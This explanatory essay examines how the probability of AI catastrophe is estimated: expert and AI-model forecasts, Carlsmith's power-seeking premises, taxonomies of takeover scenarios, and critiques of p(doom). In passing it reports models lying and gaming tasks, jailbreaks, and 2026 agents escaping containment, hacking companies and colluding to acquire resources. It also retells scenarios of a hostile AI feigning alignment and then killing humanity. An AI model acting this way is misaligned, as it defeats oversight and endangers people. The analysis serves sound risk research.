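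The panel forecasts that rapid progress would add ten years to American lives and raise the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 from 2% to 10%. These forecasts are compatible because the first is a median, which a one-in-ten chance of disaster barely affects. Quoting only one leaves out half of what the panel said about rapid progress. Longer lives also don't establish a benign outcome, since people could live to 95 in a world where they no longer decide anything important.

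### Machines as forecasters

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophe. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The published figure is the median of the forecasts from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

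The models' first forecasts put the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe at 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The last two are more than double the human experts' overall figures and close to what those experts expected under rapid progress. Perhaps the models gave rapid progress a high probability, and they also had three more months of news to draw on. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so replacing one model could move the median even if nothing in the world had changed.

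The argument for taking these forecasts seriously is that machines have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of short-range questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

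A separate contest with current human forecasters had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot.

Catastrophe is a different kind of question. Alexander describes a test by the institute about a year earlier in which models did significantly worse when they had to forecast one event assuming another had happened. They have probably improved since, but nobody has yet measured by how much. This is a problem for the dashboard because it also includes forecasts of how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Alexander adds that models, like people, have kept underestimating AI progress, which any forecast of AI catastrophe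 depends on.

A forecaster can also score well by staying close to what people already think. For some of its questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current estimate from a prediction site. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the estimate they were shown, and that none had clearly beaten it. A machine could do well on those questions by copying the estimate. On human extinction, there are many published guesses but no reliable estimate to copy.

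### Why 241 models say about 10%

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 researcher survey, word for word. Each model had to give a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, a range, a main cause and a brief explanation. Kauk ran every query five times and gave the models no web access.

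The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the same share of human researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. In 88% of answers, the models chose the difficulty of controlling systems far more intelligent than humans as the cause, over competition between developers, failures inside organisations and malicious use.

Language models learn from much of the same human writing, including the 2023 survey and many articles about it, so their answers should not be counted as 241 separate opinions. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of their explanations. Kauk thinks their position is probably an average of what people have written, shaped by the training that developers use to make models behave well. That would explain why the models agree much more closely than people do. Their median differs from the survey's 5%,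 as one would expect if they had also learned from years of public estimates such as Hinton's 10% to 20%.

Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the top of the models' ranges. This also suggests that the models were recalling familiar figures, since a forecaster working from evidence would probably reach a somewhat different number after more thought.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher probabilities, and this is harder to explain as an echo. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models have some insight into what they could do, but does not claim that the data show it. Capable models may equally have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, whose writers tend to be worried. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although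 one might expect them to if growing abilities explained the pattern.

Kauk suggests testing this directly by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether its estimate is still 10%. The dashboard's models would need a further precaution because they search the web before answering, and they can find the expert panel's forecasts there and, by now, their own.

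## Calculating a probability step by step, and judging whether it can be trusted

Most of the figures so far are single estimates, from people or language models, of the probability of a whole catastrophe. Another method is to list the events that would all have to happen for the catastrophe to occur, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. The result is still a subjective probability, but a reader who disagrees with it can see which step to dispute.

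### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy. He examined only the danger that AI systems with faulty objectives might seek power over people, because power helps with almost any objective, and that people might then permanently lose control of them.

Carlsmith had in mind systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. All six of his premises are about what happens by 2070.

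| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
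| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. The third and fifth premises, at 40% each, lower it the most. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many dangerous systems before anyone released them, but he was unsure how often a system would fool its testers. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from disempowering everybody.

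In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new estimate, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Raising both of the 40% figures to 57%, for example, would have put the estimate above 10%.

### How far the answer moves

Few people could say with confidence whether the third premise deserves 40% or 50%, yet such differences change the answer a good deal.

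| Inputs | Product |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original figures | 5.1% |
| Premises 3 and 5 at 50% instead of 40% | 8.0% |
| Premises 3 and 5 at 30% instead of 40% | 2.9% |
| Premises 1 to 5 all ten points higher | 12% |
| Premises 1 to 5 all ten points lower | 1.8% |

Two people who differ by 20 percentage points on two of the six premises, and agree on the rest, can reach final probabilities that differ by a factor of nearly three. Carlsmith's own low and high figures for the premises gave products ranging from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

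The inputs also go out of date. AI systems have since solved a Millennium Problem and broken out of test environments, so a reader today might think the first premise is already true. Setting it to 100% and leaving the others unchanged raises the product to 7.9%.

Some forecasters use a range for each step instead of a single figure. Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, with ranges spanning several orders of magnitude. He put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6% and thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. Multiplying wide ranges tends to give many low results and a few very high ones, and Bates argued that the mean of such results is misleading.

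The mean matters, though, to someone who has to make a decision. Suppose a person is 60% confident that the risk is 1% and 40% confident that it is 20%. She probably lives in the world where the risk is 1%, but her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.6%, and she should use that figure when betting. Because the risk in the world we most likely live in can be much lower than the overall probability of catastrophe, a careful speaker says which of the two they are giving.

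### Steps that depend on one another

Carlsmith's multiplication is valid because each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true. People who do their own multi-step calculations often estimate each step without assuming the earlier ones are true, which usually leads them to underestimate the risk.

If five claims each have a 50% chance of being true and are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. But if they tend to be true together, so that each claim after the first has an 80% chance when the earlier ones are true, the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.8^4, or about 20%. Multiplying the five 50% figures would understate that chance almost sevenfold.

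Carlsmith's fourth premise shows how assuming the earlier premises changes an estimate. He thought power-seeking machines were more likely than not to cause a trillion dollars of damage, assuming that dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones, look attractive and promise large profits. Considered alone, that much damage sounds unlikely. He warned that people find this adjustment hard to make, because they have to imagine the world after several surprising things have already happened. An earlier step can also make the next one less likely, as it would if the first serious accident frightened governments into acting.

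Another bias in long chains is that each extra premise tends to lower the product, because most people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If Carlsmith had added four more steps at 90% each, his 5.1% would have become 3.4%, even though the danger was the same. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a list of ways for things to go well. He didn't think this proved much, since he was by then used to his original six figures. In a short chain, though, a single premise can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

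*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, which lists what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, so humanity is safe if any one premise fails. The review suggests listing instead what would have to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Any one of those successes might not happen, so a person who starts from this second list may well arrive at a higher risk. If someone gets 5% from the first list and 50% from the second, at least one set of inputs is wrong, though neither list is the correct one to use.

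A chain of premises makes opinions easier to compare than a bare p(doom) does, because people can give their own probability for each premise. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes how Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to do this for Carlsmith's premises.

### Routes that a single chain leaves out

Even a perfectly calculated chain gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, so Carlsmith called his product a lower bound. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one that didn't look attractive. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

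*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) offers a way to check for missing routes. It defines omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans. It sorts such events into five categories, based on whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, who, and illustrates each category with a story.

| Who intends to kill | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
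|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots win legal rights and come to dominate the economy and politics. Solar panels replace farms, and most people starve. |
| States | Countries give drone fleets automatic orders to retaliate. Small border violations escalate into a world war that leaders can't stop. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One company releases a pathogen and tries to use its vaccine as a bargaining chip. |
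| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works. |
| AI systems | A social media system obtains a more general AI and takes over the internet. Once the machines no longer need people, they harvest them as raw material. |

Only the last story closely resembles Carlsmith's. Someone who carefully considered only his premises would have no estimate for a drone war or an engineered plague.

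The categories can overlap, because a state and an AI system might both intend to kill. Critch and Tsimerman therefore place each event in the first category that fits, so the five probabilities can be estimated separately and added without counting anything twice. If each were 1%, the total would be 5%, and an estimate that covered only murderous AI would miss four-fifths of it.

Their list is exhaustive only because of how they define the categories, so it is not evidence that any of them is likely. They give no probabilities. Each story also requires several steps. For people to starve by accident, robots must become common, gain rights, take over most work, win political power and then let farming disappear. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the story has a probability of about 3%. The category as a whole could be more probable, since other stories would fit it too,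 but a vivid story can easily feel more likely than the probabilities of its steps imply.

Critch and Tsimerman's classification also leaves out some of what Carlsmith counts. They consider only killing and set aside extinction through falling birth rates, whereas his fifth premise could come true with most people still alive. Adding their categories to his 5% would therefore mix two different outcomes.

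### What the risk modellers say is missing

For decades, engineers have estimated the probability of an accident by multiplying the probabilities of the failures that lead to it. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke reactor accidents down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at which 22 experts considered what it would take to do the same for AI. The European Union's code of practice already calls for developers to model their risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what those methods are.

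The nuclear approach works when engineers can list in advance how a machine might fail. A general-purpose AI system can do too many things in too many settings for anyone to write such a list, so many current risk models cover only some of the scenarios and may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still help compare safety measures, but it can't show that a system is safe.

Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting the assumption takes a lot of work because modelers must consider every pair of inputs, and five inputs make ten pairs while ten make 45. The workshop's participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building while the data were so poor, since extra detail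 can make a guess look more accurate than it is.

Step-by-step estimates are harder to make for loss of control than for most of the other dangers. Analysts of cyberattacks share a public catalogue of the steps attackers take, so two teams can at least describe an attack in the same terms. Nobody has made an equivalent for loss of control, and there are no past cases to compile one from.

Validation is the hardest gap to fill. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes described by models of AI risk have not happened, and the purpose of modelling them is to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, an experiment can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and modellers can compare the result with their assumption. They can also check which inputs barely affect the answer, as the sensitivity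 table above does for Carlsmith's estimate, but neither test would show that the final probability is right.

Participants at the workshop came close to agreeing that the field should keep several models with different assumptions instead of looking for the best one. Two models might give very different estimates of the size of a risk and still rank the same safety measures in the same order, and a government may need only the ranking. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence if the modellers had copied each other's assumptions.

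### The case against using any number in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability is not by itself a reason to act. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before doing anything about it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers or companies forecasting extinction. But a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by stopping developers from publishing their AI models, must justify this to them, and they think a forecaster can provide that justification in only three ways.

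One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. In car insurance, the choice of which cases to count may change the answer by only around 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried counting extinct animals, economic upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents with many deaths, but none of these helps to estimate how likely anybody is to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

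Another way to estimate a probability is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids of a size that nobody has seen hit the Earth, because they have records of thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency falls with size, and can calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. No such theory exists for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control that AI.

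That leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the 2022 tournament described in the last section, where a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower, even after months of trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the forecasters' written reasons were ordinary speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to help computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident. Carlsmith's rule for multiplying his premises is sound, but all six inputs are judgements, so his estimate belongs in this group too.

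A good track record can make up for a missing explanation when the subject is elections or wars. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't for loss of control over AI. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Their answers are identical on most questions. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the squared-gap scoring described earlier would need about a trillion forecasts to show who was better, and a common alternative would need about a hundred million. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million dangers ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

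The economist and writer Tim Harford (2026) argues in *The problem with P(doom)* that scoring a forecast by setting a deadline and waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone. He also doubts that an accurate number would be much use on its own. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a minister told only that the probability is 10% wouldn't know which precautions to take, because each of Critch and Tsimerman's five categories calls for different ones.

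Narayanan and Kapoor show that nobody has measured the risk of extinction from AI, and that no one's record is good enough for us to trust their figure automatically. Their conclusions about policy are less well supported. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident that a policy would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high, which seems a fair addition.

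### Deciding without a number

Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that people who try to influence the future often express "bets" about it through their actions, whether or not they make a forecast.

Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. If the chance of the disaster without the rule is p, the rule prevents an expected loss of p times $5 trillion, which equals its cost when p is 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule purely because of its cost is acting as if p were below 0.2%, even if it has never stated a probability.

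This reply works against anyone who thinks refusing to estimate a risk is neutral. It also makes officials' task easier, because they only have to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, and people who disagree about the exact figure may agree on that. A later section covers the further problems raised by acting on much smaller probabilities of much larger losses.

But a decision can imply a number without giving any evidence for it. The 0.2% came from the assumed cost and benefits of the rule, not from anything about AI. The most doubtful assumption may be that the rule would halve the risk, and p(doom) does not help with checking that. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers noted that judging a policy requires an estimate of what it would change, and that this is unusually hard for AI because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A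 government may also reject a rule for reasons other than cost, such as a belief that the state has no right to impose it, in which case its decision implies nothing about p.

### Ranges instead of single figures

A single probability doesn't show how much of it rests on evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes a way to show this and illustrates it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A person asked for a single probability might reasonably say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from ignorance and would close if the person saw the other sides.

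Lohn divides an expert's view of AI risk into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. He applies this to the sceptics and the worried experts from the debate in the last section, who began with probabilities of 0.1% and 25% respectively.

| Group | Certain of catastrophe | Certain of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
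|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried experts | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

These divisions are hypothetical, because nobody asked the participants about their ignorance. They show that two groups could see equally strong evidence *for* catastrophe and still give probabilities 250 times apart, if one group saw much stronger evidence against it. Debating how dangerous AI is would then not address their disagreement, and the groups would do better to discuss the sceptics' reasons for feeling safe.

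The method becomes less convincing when Lohn combines the views of several experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief falls to about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming, and that his figures, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify something unknowable.

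A very wide range may also be honest but give little guidance. An official who hears that the Belief in catastrophe is 0.05% and its Plausibility is 99.85% learns that experts know very little, but still has to decide about the safety rule. The most practical part of Lohn's proposal, which needs no arithmetic, is his advice that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is both for and against the catastrophe.

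### Testing forecasts on smaller harms

People can at least check forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens. Harford sees this as an advantage of the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, which includes AI models' forecasts of disasters that kill as few as a thousand people. If those disasters prove much more or less common than forecast, readers will have reason to doubt the forecasts of larger disasters too.

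Forecasters can also look for early signs that bear directly on the risk of catastrophe. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters which future events would be most informative about the risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since they accept that people can forecast progress in AI and learn from the results.

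Small harms are a poor guide to large ones if the two have different causes. The same physics governs small and huge asteroid impacts, but a forecaster could predict AI-driven cyberattacks and infrastructure faults perfectly without knowing whether a superintelligent system would try to disempower humanity. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Extrapolating from those deaths would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply to today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

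A useful test would therefore have to involve the feared mechanism on a smaller scale, and Carlsmith's fourth premise describes such an event. If systems that people had lost control of caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 would be 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, on his original figures. If many APS systems worked for decades and nothing of the sort happened, his estimate should fall a lot. Either result would be much better evidence than anyone has now, though by his own account "things are looking dire" by the time the first could be observed.

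## Explaining why catastrophe might be expected

Carlsmith wrote his premises for readers willing to multiply probabilities. Most people come across the case for expecting catastrophe in a popular book or a story about the near future, whose writers have to convince them that the danger is real before any probability will mean much to them.

The best-known version of this argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren’t telling us* (2025) describes MIRI as probably the first organised group dedicated to preventing AI from destroying the world. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, quotes the book's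 central claim that building superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same case in a free introduction for newcomers.

### The argument in plain words

Without technical terms, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers train modern AI systems and do not write them line by line.
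2. Training may give a system goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Whatever its goals, a system can usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and has more money, computers and influence.
4. A system far more capable than people could win a conflict with them.
5. If that happened once, people might have no chance to correct the mistake.
6. Each developer expects a rival to go ahead anyway, so nobody waits until it is safe.

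Hardly anyone disputes that developers train AI systems instead of writing them. As Scher and colleagues explain, an automated process sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a system behaves. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in the weights that goes with a particular input, but nobody can adjust them by hand to install a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Developers therefore can't guarantee good behaviour by checking the design, as an engineer might check a bridge, but this doesn't mean the behaviour will be bad. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. Testing an AI system can likewise substitute for understanding it, as long as the system behaves the same way after the test.

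It is harder to establish whether training gives systems the wrong goals. A goal here is whatever a system reliably acts to bring about, and it need not involve feelings. Scher and colleagues point out that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, although developers try hard to prevent both. This is good evidence that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but weaker evidence of a goal that would set a system against humanity. A model that cheats on a programming test may have learned only that cheating raises its score. Scher and colleagues also mention jailbreaks, messages that trick a model into giving answers its developers tried to block. Jailbreaks show that the training is fragile, but the harmful aim comes from the user.

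Carlsmith's point that power helps with almost any objective also applies to staying switched on, because a system can't finish its task once someone has shut it down. Evidence that systems act on this used to come mostly from theory and laboratory tests. In a post that shares the book's title and marks its first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. They write that swarms of agents worked together to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and internet access, and investigate their own mortality.

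These events support the step better than any thought experiment could. But the agents were at least partly trying to do well on tasks people had set them, and taking extra computing power for that is very different from seeking permanent power. Yudkowsky and colleagues also borrow the word "civilizations" for these groups, which makes them sound more stable than they were, since they kept getting wiped out and starting again.

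Bensinger and colleagues begin their case that AI could overpower people by arguing that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. In the board game Go, machines went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of Go and played far better than any human after three days. For a more recent example outside games, Yudkowsky and colleagues cite the hacking ability that Anthropic found in its model Mythos by March 2026, which they put at the level of a nation state. Hacking is better evidence than Go because a system that tried to escape or steal money would do it over computer networks.

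The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a quantity of power. He argues that any system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to level off just short of human ability. He adds that models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is a convincing answer to doubts that machines will overtake people, but a less convincing one to the point about experiments, since a very intelligent system might design a weapon in an afternoon and still need months, a laboratory and people willing to help to test it.

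Engineers usually make things safe by studying failures, as they did with flying. Scher and colleagues think the hardest alignment problems are likely to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Nobody can test this claim directly. The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence. People survived them and can learn from them, but OpenAI told the public only at the end of July, and in August the incidents turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied.

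Speed matters a good deal, because gradual progress would give people more small failures to learn from. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* an estimate by METR that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers and no humans than the best human researchers and no AI. That would leave much less time to correct mistakes, though fast progress does not by itself make a failure permanent.

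Evidence of competitive pressure is easy to find. Company leaders who warn of catastrophe continue to build AI, and Musk has indicated that he takes part because AI development would continue without him. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, calling the contest "a race towards the edge of a cliff". But competition is dangerous in this way only if the technology itself is dangerous, and competitors can sometimes agree to slow down. In July 2026, 1,100 employees of the competing companies asked for tools to pace AI development.

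### Evolution, chess, gorillas and aircraft

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain how training can produce unintended goals. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sugar helped them when food was scarce. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception, which let people satisfy the old desires without having more children. The comparison shows that a process can reward one thing and produce a creature that wants another, and that the difference may not show until the creature has new options. But it is misleading because nobody supervised evolution, whereas AI companies test their models, change the training and try again. Most people also still love their children, so human desires are closer to what evolution rewarded than the sweetener example suggests.

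Newcomers often ask how exactly a machine would defeat everyone. A beginner who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. In the same way, someone can expect AI to win a conflict without being able to say how. But chess players start with equal forces, and even a perfect player can't win with only a king. An AI system would start with whatever people had already given it or failed to protect, such as computers, money or weapons, so the comparison becomes more accurate as people hand over more.

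The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the comparison with animals in 2015, when he said that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do. The comparison illustrates how a species can lose control of its future to neighbours who don't hate it. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) objects that it depicts helplessness without explaining it. He argues that anyone who uses it still has to identify what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who may resist. He is right, and the two cases also differ because humans build AI and can test it first, which gorillas couldn't do with humans.

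Speakers who compare AI to an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, as in the Boeing example, want to show that nobody normally accepts such a risk. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear power, where people take strict precautions against much less likely and much smaller disasters. The aircraft comparison is too mild in one respect, because people can refuse to board a plane but can't opt out of the risk from AI. It can persuade an audience that a 10% risk would be intolerable, but it gives them no reason to believe that the risk is 10%.

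### *AI 2027* and its sequel

A scenario goes further than a comparison by describing what might happen month by month. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI speeds up its research and its rivals remain three to nine months behind. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look*.

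In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way, releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. The other ending, in which developers slow down, was meant to be more hopeful, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* still summarizes *AI 2027* as predicting "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

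As with Critch and Tsimerman's stories, details make this one more persuasive but less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040. If half of those cases involve biological weapons, and a tenth of those happen in 2030, the chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 using biological weapons is 0.5%. Each further detail, such as the chemical spray that triggers the infection in the story, lowers the chance.

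People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. The second estimate was about three times as high, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone. The combination seemed more likely because the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension. A reader of *AI 2027* may similarly find extinction by drone and engineered disease easier to believe in than extinction in general.

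Critics can make the opposite mistake and reject the general claim because one detail is implausible. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their story "one of many possible futures", so proving that the chemical spray wouldn't work would not prove that people will keep control of AI.

The scenario's title has also caused confusion. When the group published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. If 2027 had a 15% chance and every other year had less, it would be the most likely year, but AGI would still probably not arrive then. They added a note about this in November 2025. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the note just after giving Alexander's odds of human extinction, and remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away. A reader could easily conclude that the group had named 2027 as the most likely year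 for the end of humanity, which happens in 2030 in the scenario.

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published the sequel, *AI 2040*, in July and call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It makes up for a weakness of *AI 2027* as an explanation, because readers frightened by *AI 2027* can now see what the group wants done. However, its starting point may already be out of date. By November, the group's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

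### Whether anything could prove the case wrong

Good behaviour by an AI system is some evidence that it is safe, but it may be weak evidence, because a hostile system could behave well while biding its time, like the one in *AI 2027*. Suppose someone thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or secretly hostile, and gives it a test that a safe system would certainly pass and a hostile one would pass nine times in ten. A pass should raise their probability that the system is safe only from 50% to about 53%. Passing a test that hostile systems usually failed would be much stronger evidence, so anyone making the case for catastrophe should be able to name a test whose result would reassure them. Otherwise, a critic could complain that nothing would ever count against the case, since believers call misbehaviour a warning and can dismiss good behaviour as a pretence.

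The *AI 2027* group has answered the complaint by making predictions that can fail and then grading them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Others have also graded the predictions. *AI 2027 tracker*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, counted 27 of 53 as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind, while the rest were only starting to emerge or could not yet be tested. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

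In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, a speed-up that came five months later in the story. Less than three months before, the chance of this was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. Their forecast was testable, and it failed because they had underestimated how much AI would speed up research.

This record is a good reason to take seriously the group's forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It hardly tests the group's prediction that a capable system will turn on people, which could be wrong even if all the earlier predictions come true.

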